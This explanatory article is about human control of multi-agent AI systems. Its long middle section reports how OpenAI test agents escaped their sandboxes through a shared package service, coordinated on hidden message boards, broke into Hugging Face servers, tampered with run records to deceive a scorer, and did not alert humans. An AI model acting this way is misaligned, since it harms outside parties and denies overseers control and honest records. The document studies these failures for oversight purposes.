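# Human control over coordinated groups of autonomous agents: control boundaries and unsolved research problems

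## What does it mean for people to control a group of agents?

An AI agent is a system that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats, without a person directing each step. Most agents now in use run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. They write software, answer customers and book travel, and increasingly several of them work on the same task or in the same files. Human control of such a group is people's ability to direct it, see what it does, limit its effects, stop it, reverse what is reversible, and answer for the outcome. The study of this control draws on computer security, decades of research into how people supervise automated machinery, and the debate about autonomous weapons, the source of the term "meaningful human control".

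### How agents become a group

A language model by itself only produces output, mostly text. The harness, a second piece of software, runs the agent's loop by turning the model's output into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and feeding the results back to the model as new input. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a program that uses a language model as an agent only if it has this loop. The harness can also include approval checkpoints, where an action waits until a person allows it.

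Two or more agents form an agent group when the actions of one affect another, whether or not anyone intended it. At OpenAI in 2026, for example, agents that the company meant to keep apart began to coordinate. In the simplest kind of group, an agent called the orchestrator divides a job and assigns the parts to other agents. Coding assistants already work this way. When a user asks for a booking page on a website, the agent that receives the request launches separate workers for the page, the database behind it, and the tests. Each assignment is an example of delegation, in which one agent gives another a task and the authority to perform it.

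Agents can also coordinate by message, with none of them in charge. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on, in ordinary prose, to an agent that handles bookings. The message doesn't give a departure airport or cabin class, so the booking agent makes its usual assumption, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books the contractor a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

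The remaining route is a shared environment, which is anything that several agents can read or change, such as files, accounts, services or markets. One agent's work there becomes another's starting point, even if the two never exchange messages. For example, when two colleagues' assistants manage the same calendar, one may move a meeting to clear a morning, and the other may then see that the morning is free and fill it. Another case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, one agent there made up a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

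This last route is a particular problem for control because a person who reads only the agents' messages can miss it. It may also be the most common. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found few that had deliberately connected their agents, apart from coding tools with an orchestrator. But the firms did have many separate agents that could interact through documents, calendars and code, so a firm may have an agent group without having decided to build one.

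Checking each agent separately does not guarantee control of the group. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that errors tolerable in one agent can compound across a network, and that a group of agents can have capabilities or goals that no single member has.

### Six abilities that can come apart

Most accounts of oversight describe a person overseeing one system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise the EU AI Act as requiring that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene, override the system and reverse its results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor, decide and intervene. For a group, it is useful to distinguish six abilities, because people can keep some of them while losing others.

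Suppose a company hands its purchasing to ten agents. An orchestrator receives the month's requirements, six agents look for suppliers, two negotiate, and one places orders and pays. The purchasing manager must approve any order above €5,000. She asks for forty laptops at about €900 each. Every supplier is low on stock, so the orchestrator splits the purchase into eight orders of five laptops, at about €4,500 an order. Each order is below the threshold, so she is not asked to approve any of them.

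| Ability | What the manager still has | What she has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | She can change the instructions to the orchestrator | Negotiating agents already at work continue on the old ones |
| See | A log shows every order and payment | No log shows that eight orders make up one purchase of €36,000 |
| Limit | The €5,000 cap holds for each order | Nothing caps the total |
| Stop | She can shut down the orchestrator | The agents it launched keep running |
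| Reverse | She can cancel orders that have not shipped | She cannot take back the budget figure that an agent gave a supplier |
| Answer for | Company rules name her as responsible | She cannot explain a decision that she neither made nor saw |

This can all happen without a faulty agent. For example, workers keep running after their orchestrator is shut down if nobody has arranged for the shutdown signal to reach them. Reid and colleagues propose sending the signal to every agent the orchestrator launched, with a limit on how long each agent can run as a fallback. They also want reviewers to have the authority to pause work, revoke access to tools and roll back actions, since otherwise people "can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene".

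The abilities also depend on one another. The manager cannot stop a purchase that she does not know is under way, and if she stops it late, she can undo only what the suppliers let her cancel. Answering for the outcome is the exception, because a company can assign that responsibility even after the other five abilities are gone. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, describes the result, in which the person nearest the system becomes a "moral crumple zone" and absorbs the blame for failures that a much wider arrangement of designers, managers and procedures produced.

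### Approving, supervising, and setting limits in advance

The usual labels for people's different positions towards a group of agents, "in the loop" and "on the loop", are vague. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces these spatial labels with a causal distinction. A person who must approve each action is a gate, because the process yields nothing without that person's contribution. A supervisor with a power to intervene is a switch, because the process runs by default and the supervisor can redirect or halt it. The practical difference shows if the person falls asleep. A payment that needs a manager's signature does not go out, while one that goes out unless she objects within an hour still does.

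Baum and Laux add an "anticipatory" position, in which a person fixes constraints and limits of authority before the system runs and revises them after seeing how it behaved. Their example is a self-driving car. The driver confirms each lane change, can override the choice of route, and cannot possibly react in time to emergency braking, but can adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are. One person can therefore hold all three positions towards one machine. (Usage varies. Baum and Laux count advance limits as a form of "on the loop", while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) speaks of a human "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.)

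Requiring a person's approval gives the most control over a single action but works worst when there are many. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since, as Anthropic points out, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described users who stop paying attention to what they approve, and in August 2026 the company made automated checks the default on most paid plans. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and calls approval of every action impossible for an agent on a long task. With ten agents, there are more prompts to review, and each is less informative. If the manager had approved all eight laptop orders one at a time, each would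 have looked just as harmless.

Supervision takes less of a person's time but requires more judgment about when to step in. Experienced users seem to move towards it on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a study in which such users approved fewer single steps but interrupted more often when something looked unusual. In that case one person was watching one agent, whereas in a group the unusual thing may be a total or pattern that doesn't appear in any single agent's output. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that the orchestrator request human review when behaviour across the whole group looks odd or costs pile up. That would help with many faults, but in the purchasing team the agent responsible for requesting review would be the one that split the order.

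*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for setting limits in advance. It argues that reacting to single actions defeats the purpose of delegating, and that reacting to patterns comes too late, because some harmful patterns are recognizable only once they are complete. In its example, an agent handles a research-group leader's correspondence and has a good reason for each meeting it declines. Over a week, however, the refusals fall mostly on students who wanted supervision, which the leader would never have accepted as a policy.

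Their remedy is a written "normative agenda" that states the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, what to weigh in unclear cases, and when the agent must hand control back to a person. The leader inspects the results and revises the agenda for the next round. Approval and supervision therefore remain, and the advance limits determine when each applies. For the purchasing team, the agenda might cap total spending on each kind of item and require the manager's involvement once spending reaches 80% of the cap.

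Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda is only a statement of intent if no available mechanism can make the agent follow it. In that case, they conclude, people should postpone the deployment rather than lower the standard. Their account is also philosophical and concerns a single agent. A leader who inspects one agent's week can at least find a pattern of refusals in its record, but if the same refusals are spread over ten agents, each record may look fine.

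### Meaningful human control

Someone can occupy any of these positions and still not be in control. Most later work starts from the account that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which they wrote about weapons. They argue that being in the loop is not enough if a person merely presses a button whenever a light goes on, or does not understand what the machine can do. They borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They allow that process to include machines, and derive two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

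The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, meaning that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. A run of good results does not show that a system meets this condition. The paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background, and so would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

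The reasons may belong to designers, managers or legislators, not only the operator, and deciding whose count is itself a moral question. In the purchasing team, the reason behind the €5,000 rule is presumably that a person should look at any large commitment, but the agents tracked only the rule. Baum and colleagues describe this kind of failure in terms of how distant a reason is from an action. A system can respond perfectly to close reasons, such as "this supplier has only five in stock", but not at all to the broader plans and commitments behind the action.

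A group increases that distance. The agent that makes the payment learns the manager's reason only through the orchestrator's wording of the task, and perhaps through a shared file, and each step can omit the part that mattered. Where agents serve different people, as with the two assistants in one calendar, there may be no single set of reasons for the group to track. By this definition, nobody can establish tracking by testing the members one by one. The test is to change the reason, for example by telling the orchestrator that cash is short this month, and see whether the group's purchases as a whole change too.

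The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that this same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, and the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, then nobody satisfies the condition, even if everyone is conscientious.

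That is close to the normal state of an agent group. The ten purchasing agents may come from three vendors, each of which understands its own product, while the manager is responsible for all ten and no one has studied what they do together. In the paper's comparison, a pilot must check before take-off that the aircraft will let them do their duty, and its designers must make that check feasible. But when a group's behaviour arises from interaction, there is little to check until the agents have run together.

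One option is to relax the condition, as Longo does for drone swarms by asking for at least one responsible "human or institution" with the right understanding. This fits how organisations work, and a company might well meet the relaxed condition by pooling what its engineers, buyers and lawyers know. But the original account treats knowledge in one department and responsibility in another as a gap. The stricter version seems better for groups because it gives a company a definite task, which is to find or train one person who understands the group as a whole and knows they are responsible for its effects.

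A system that meets both conditions is not necessarily good. For example, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is guilty.

### The control boundary

*Meaningful human control* (2021) describes tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements, which do not tell an engineer where to place a check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hint at an answer with the example of an automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists. A city can keep the car under control by giving it a separate lane. Similarly, people who cannot be sure how a system will respond can still restrict what it can act on.

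For agents, that restriction takes the form of a control boundary, the set of points where software or a person can block a group's actions and messages. Its designers intend every effect the group has on the outside world, and every message between its members, to pass through these points. The purchasing team's boundary would include the payment system, the outgoing mail, the channel between the agents and any file they share. Baum and colleagues class such measures as "external containment", in contrast to training the agent to behave well. Their examples include network limits, monitors that alert a person, and sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability. A boundary may also have gaps its designers did not intend, such as a forgotten shared folder that lets agents bypass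 it.

A control boundary can contain the owner's own group of agents or protect a system from other people's groups. The owner knows how many agents are in the group and can read their logs, set their permissions and shut them down. An agent firewall is software at a control boundary that checks messages or actions against rules before they take effect. The same program could serve either purpose, but a defensive firewall, which protects a system from other people's groups, has less information about the agents and less control over them. For example, if a supplier receives several of those laptop orders, its firewall can require identification, limit the number of orders or reject them. But the firewall has no access to the instructions behind the orders, may not detect that they come from one group, and cannot stop the agents that sent them.

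How much either kind of boundary can achieve depends on the governance tier, meaning how much common authority binds the agents that interact. Reid and colleagues distinguish three:

- Under singular governance, one organisation owns and governs every agent in the group.
- Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents in a shared environment under rules they have agreed.
- In an open environment, no common authority exists, and each party starts from distrust and verifies what it can.

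An owner can move to a different tier without noticing. The purchasing team belongs to one company, but once a supplier uses its own agent to answer the negotiators, the group includes an agent that the company cannot inspect, instruct or switch off.

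## What happened when OpenAI's isolated agents began to coordinate in 2026?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI owned all the agents, ran their servers and kept their logs, so this was the governance tier where control should be easiest. The company had not meant the agents to be a group, and it gave each one its own task and its own sandbox with no direct internet access.

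Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts published on the same day in August. One is a technical report in which OpenAI describes the events and its response. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what the agents wrote to one another and why they acted as they did. OpenAI admitted the three investigators to its offices for this work. Two were from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

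The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called the flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards in its customers' versions. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

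The sandboxes had one opening. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from its internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial package service. OpenAI intended this copy only to supply software, but it was also a shared environment because many agents used it, at first with the same login.

### Notes in the package service, May to early July

The first agents to leave notes in the package service were in training and stuck on their tasks. On May 8, one had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to reach the internet through the package service, failed, and happened to leave a file behind. On May 12, an agent that lacked a protein database file deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the service found notes like this and began to add their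 own. None of them had to break in, because the login OpenAI had given them for fetching packages also let them write files.

By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the service, partly with the help of one another's notes. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how, that same month, OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as another message board and made some of their edits under its administrator's name. Willison (2026) noted in September that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. OpenAI disclosed neither case at the time.

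People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble on at least three occasions before the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Date | The signal | Who saw it | The response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent was using the message board, and agents had forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI's account mentions none |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders, who traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
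| July 5 | The package service had failed the night before under heavy agent traffic | Incident responders, who found that agents had gained administrator rights | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and switched to a rebuilt copy |

The June 27 decision looks worst in hindsight because agents had obtained administrator rights over the package service the day before, and kept and used them for another week.

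After July 5, OpenAI paused some evaluations while it dealt with the flaw that had given agents those rights. It removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. On July 6 it reported the flaw to the service's developer, and on July 7 the cyber evaluations resumed. Neither account gives a fuller reason for the restart, but the sequence suggests that OpenAI treated the matter as a software vulnerability that it had now closed. Although responders had found the message board on June 27, the company concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that it existed or why communication between agents mattered.

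### How the agents found one another again

The rebuild erased the old messages. By the afternoon of July 8, a day after the evaluations resumed, agents were exchanging messages again, through a different feature of the same service.

Most of the conditions that had led to the first board remained. The rebuilt service still handled many agents at once and let each see traces of what the others had fetched. An agent could leave text there using only the permissions it needed to install a package. Many of the tasks were still impossible. The research model had also been through training while the first board was open, and OpenAI said this probably made the idea of another board more obvious.

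At about 23:00 UTC that evening, an agent started the board that became the most important. The agent could not solve its task as intended, because the flaw it was supposed to use gave no way to retrieve the flag. While looking for another way, it noticed traces of other agents, inferred that some might have the same task, and posted a request for help. Other agents searching the service for similar reasons found the message. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

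The founder did not know that another board had opened a few hours earlier. This independent rediscovery is good evidence that closing any one channel would not have been enough. Investigators also found agents communicating elsewhere in the package service and on outside sites, although OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages within the service.

### Dividing the work and handing it on

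About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget introduced itself. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects so that it could take over the research. Although no person had given this successor authority over any other agent, it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and many of those agents passed parts of the work on. When Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that led back to the successor.

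The investigators estimate that one coordinating agent sent roughly 20% of all assignments on July 9 and 5% by July 11, as others took on the same role. Agents also developed rules for shared files and tools. Some items had an "owner", and an agent could post a HOLD or a VETO to stop others from acting. In one case, a file that a team depended on disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and restored the file from its own copy. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and stopped making changes itself. In another case, an agent proposed a risky step but allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, so the procedure offered no real check. On July 13, after one agent had posted under another's name by mistake, agents began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent an instruction.

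Some agents took risks for the rest. An experiment might crash the agent that ran it or make its task impossible to finish, so coordinators recruited agents with little computing budget left. One volunteer ran such an experiment and never reported back, and the others warned everyone against repeating it. A lone agent could not have learned from experiments like these, since a failure would have ended its run. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. By July 13, the group had not found the general way of passing the test that it was looking for.

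### The break-in and its detection

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return files it should have kept private. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

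At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once. The investigators do not know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. All eleven agents they had identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents continued and a new coordinator emerged. On July 13, the agents regained administrator rights over OpenAI's package service, and Hugging Face shut them out of its systems the same day.

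Hugging Face was the first to make the attack public. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system without saying whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alarm on July 19 because agents were attacking the company's internal systems. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and had picked up material that earlier agents had left in the package service, so they could continue the earlier agents' work without exchanging messages with them. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs that day. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation.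 OpenAI did not connect the two cases until then, nine days after the break-in began. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI says that it has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, and that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### Which agents took part

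OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. The tasks they discussed there were mostly difficult ones that no model has ever solved. Such tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898) but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

A task that was never solved is not necessarily impossible, since a better model might still solve it. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of tasks are impossible to solve as intended, which is higher than OpenAI's figure. Whichever figure is right, the pattern matches the agents' chains of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it acts), which show that agents typically looked for another route only after concluding that the intended one was closed.

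Participation also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of written reasoning that OpenAI allowed an agent. Some agents in the evaluation were allowed far more than the company's products offer. An agent that runs for days has more time to come across the board, whereas one with a solvable task may finish before it looks. OpenAI similarly explained that the longer a model worked, the more chance it had to probe its sandbox. The pattern therefore does not prove that more reasoning made a model more willing to break rules.

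Once agents were on the board, budget and difficulty seem to have mattered much less. Of the 533 agents already active there when the attack began, more than 90% joined, some perhaps only briefly. The share had been about 20% until one agent showed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server. Such wide participation is the most worrying part of the case for anyone trying to control such a group, because the behaviour of agents that never found the board would have given little warning of it.

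### Why they joined, and which held back

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer, the program that grades the test, worked. Within hours of the main board's opening, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had concluded from the paper that describes ExploitGym that the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not obtained its flag in the intended way. Early reports assumed instead that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, for instance, explained the attack as a search for an answer key that might be on Hugging Face's servers.

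The conclusion was wrong because OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Agents tried to deceive the scorer and tamper with the records of their own actions. Investigators found small alterations in about 7% of the records they examined.

To identify motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

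- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or the records of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted credentials or infrastructure that the group could use.
- 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

About 60 of them were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they found the two leading motives hard to separate. OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The investigators' version seems better supported, because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept looking. Still, solutions were clearly part of the motive.

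The agents knew the attack was outside their task. They were instructed to use only the intended flaw, and the investigators found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One agent wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One recognised the activity on the board as malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and decided against it on ethical grounds, but kept using the stolen access. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account and asked on the board for consent. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the email was never sent.

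So the group could restrain its members, but no person had a say in its standards. Wijk and colleagues searched all their records for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, but none of them did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and others raised their concern on the message board instead.

### What the investigators could and could not examine

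The investigation covered June 26 to July 13 and seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on, about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The investigators did not see the company's report before it was published and had no mandate to check it.

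The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They could not question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they depended on the company for data. During the first two visits they worked from about 285 records of agents' runs, which held only around 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 more, with some overlap, and the investigators estimate that the final set captured a little over 90% of what happened on the board. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public, and it limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote word for word. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. METR accepted no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators also acknowledge that, in wording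 the report, they considered that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

AI did most of the reading for the investigation. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes one researcher's joke that it was a "slop-vestigation". The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

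These limits affect some findings more than others. The message count is the least affected because it comes from a copy of the board itself. Investigators sorted the messages with simple text searches and traced nearly all of a random sample of 100 to individual agents. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on an AI model's judgment of what counts as taking part. The findings about motives are weaker still, since they depend both on that model's interpretation and on the assumption that an agent's written reasoning reflects what drove it.

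### "Rogue" agents or a failure of containment?

The BBC's headline said that OpenAI's AI "went rogue". Techdirt objects that this wording personifies software and hides more important issues. On this view, the case is mainly about people's decisions. OpenAI set tasks that nobody could complete, gave persistent models days to work on them, turned off safeguards, and connected thousands of supposedly separate agents to one service. In a July post, Willison cited another commentator who asked whether this was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt" and was puzzled that OpenAI had noticed nothing. A stunt seems unlikely, because Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack before anyone had linked it to OpenAI.

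By contrast, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied, and called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system planning and carrying out such an operation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she personally saw the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last.

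OpenAI's position is between the two. It accepts that the agents' behaviour was misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their developers did not intend, but calls the case an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In its favour, the company reports a preliminary experiment in which the model's tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its former level under the harness and instructions that customers use. This large drop suggests that configuration matters a great deal. But OpenAI's description of the experiment does not mention a board full of other agents urging the model on, as there was when nearly all the agents joined.

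Calling the behaviour an "outlier" also understates it, because it had been going on since May, in several training runs and on more than one outside site. OpenAI's own review found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the research model's training runs.

Neither label fits the evidence completely. "Rogue" suggests that the agents had abandoned their task, but most of them were still trying to get a passing score for themselves or for others. A failure of containment explains how they got out, but not why so many continued after writing that they should not. The rebuild of July 6 is a rough test of the containment view. OpenAI fixed a flaw it had found and wiped the board, but within two days agents had a new board and a new route to the internet. The test is incomplete because the impossible tasks and the shared service were both still there,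 and removing either might have prevented what followed. Still, the people who approved the restart had fixed the software without addressing the agents' habit of looking for one another.

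## Why can a group break a rule that each of its agents obeys?

OpenAI's agents broke rules individually as well as together. Control is harder when a group breaks a rule although every member keeps to its own limits, as when eight laptop orders of about €4,500 each fall under a €5,000 threshold. Part of the explanation is how agents affect one another. The rest is a proven limit on what a monitor can detect by checking one run at a time.

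### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though people want them to. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them not to.

The contractor's business-class ticket was a case of miscoordination, since both agents were trying to book the right trip. Two assistants that work for different bosses and keep moving each other's meetings are in conflict. OpenAI's message board was a case of collusion, because agents pooled their findings on a test they were supposed to take separately.

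Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. Better communication reduces miscoordination but also gives agents more ways to collude. OpenAI had trained its research model to collaborate, which is useful in a team of coding agents but harmful in an exam.

### How errors spread

Reid and colleagues write that roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems was miscoordination between agents. That figure comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri and colleagues studied more than 200 traces (recorded runs) from seven software frameworks for building agent groups. With six expert annotators, they identified 14 kinds of failure and sorted them into faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. In the April 2025 version of the paper, misalignment between agents makes up 36.94% of the failures they labelled. One run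 can contain several failures, so this is not the share of runs that failed because of poor coordination.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) later counted failures by run, using an enlarged version of the same dataset with 1,642 traces. It finds misalignment between agents in 53.3% of traces, design faults in 58.1% and poor checking in 55.2%, so coordination is a common problem but not the dominant one. Neither count gives an error rate per message, which would require knowing how often the agents handed work to one another. For that calculation, the paper had to leave out 597 traces from one framework because 95% of its logs show no change of speaker. A supervisor who relied on those logs would also struggle to tell how often work changed hands.

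Annotators for *AgentAsk* (2025) classified each message between agents in 824 logs and agreed closely with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper identifies chains of errors, where one mistake leads to the next, as a root cause of group failure. Reid and colleagues describe a similar result from a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the executor and critic corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes.

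An executor that faithfully carries out a flawed plan has followed its instructions. The group breaks the rule that the result should serve the user's purpose, but nobody assigned that rule to any agent.

### False consensus

Asking several agents the same question and taking the majority answer can reduce errors, unless they all make the same mistakes. If each of three agents is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and a person who sees three matching answers becomes more confident for no good reason.

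Real models are somewhere in between. Reid and colleagues report that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and attribute this to an evaluation of over 350 models. But in the original study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the 60% comes from a leaderboard called Helm, where 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question there has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. On a larger leaderboard run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42.3%. Most of those questions have ten options, however, so random choice would produce agreement only 12.7% of the time. The less-quoted 42.3% is therefore more striking, because it is more than three times the chance rate, while the 60% is nearly twice.

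Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A buyer who chooses the two best models may therefore get a pair whose errors are less independent than those of two mediocre models.

The comparison with chance probably overstates how alike the models are. It assumes that all wrong options are equally plausible, but many exam questions have one especially plausible wrong answer, and a few have errors in the answer key. The reason models agree on a wrong answer makes little difference to a group that votes, because that answer still wins the vote.

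Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades another. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In a simulated job market, each firm followed a reasonable rule of ranking real résumés with a language model and interviewing the top quarter. With 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' choices had been independent.

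In these tests the models answered separately, but agents that see one another's answers may also conform. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds and ended with a wrong answer. It classifies the communication failures in those runs so that monitors can detect them earlier, and notes that several causes may interact in one failure. Because the study focused on failed runs, it cannot show how often discussion corrects a group's wrong answer.

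*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two such failures among agents that estimated probabilities. In one, peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, later agents in a sequence committed to a confident estimate without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence.

### Authority that grows through delegation

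Permissions can combine the way errors do. Suppose the purchasing team's search agents are not allowed to pay anyone, but one of them asks the paying agent to send a supplier a deposit to hold some stock, and the paying agent sends it. The search agent is allowed to send messages and the paying agent is allowed to pay, so neither exceeds its permissions, but the group has paid a deposit that no person authorised.

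Security engineers call the paying agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority to carry out a request that has none. According to Reid and colleagues, agents built on language models are especially prone to this because developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind a request. An agent may even launch a new agent with permissions that the first one lacks. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each delegate less authority than its delegator holds and checking every sensitive action against what a person has currently approved.

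### Could general capability first appear in a group?

Groups of agents can combine skills as well as permissions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of weaker agents whose skills and tools complement one another. The paper defines AGI as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI will instead arrive as a single model, which its developer can test before release.

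They illustrate the idea with a financial report that none of the agents could produce alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and an orchestrator combines the results.

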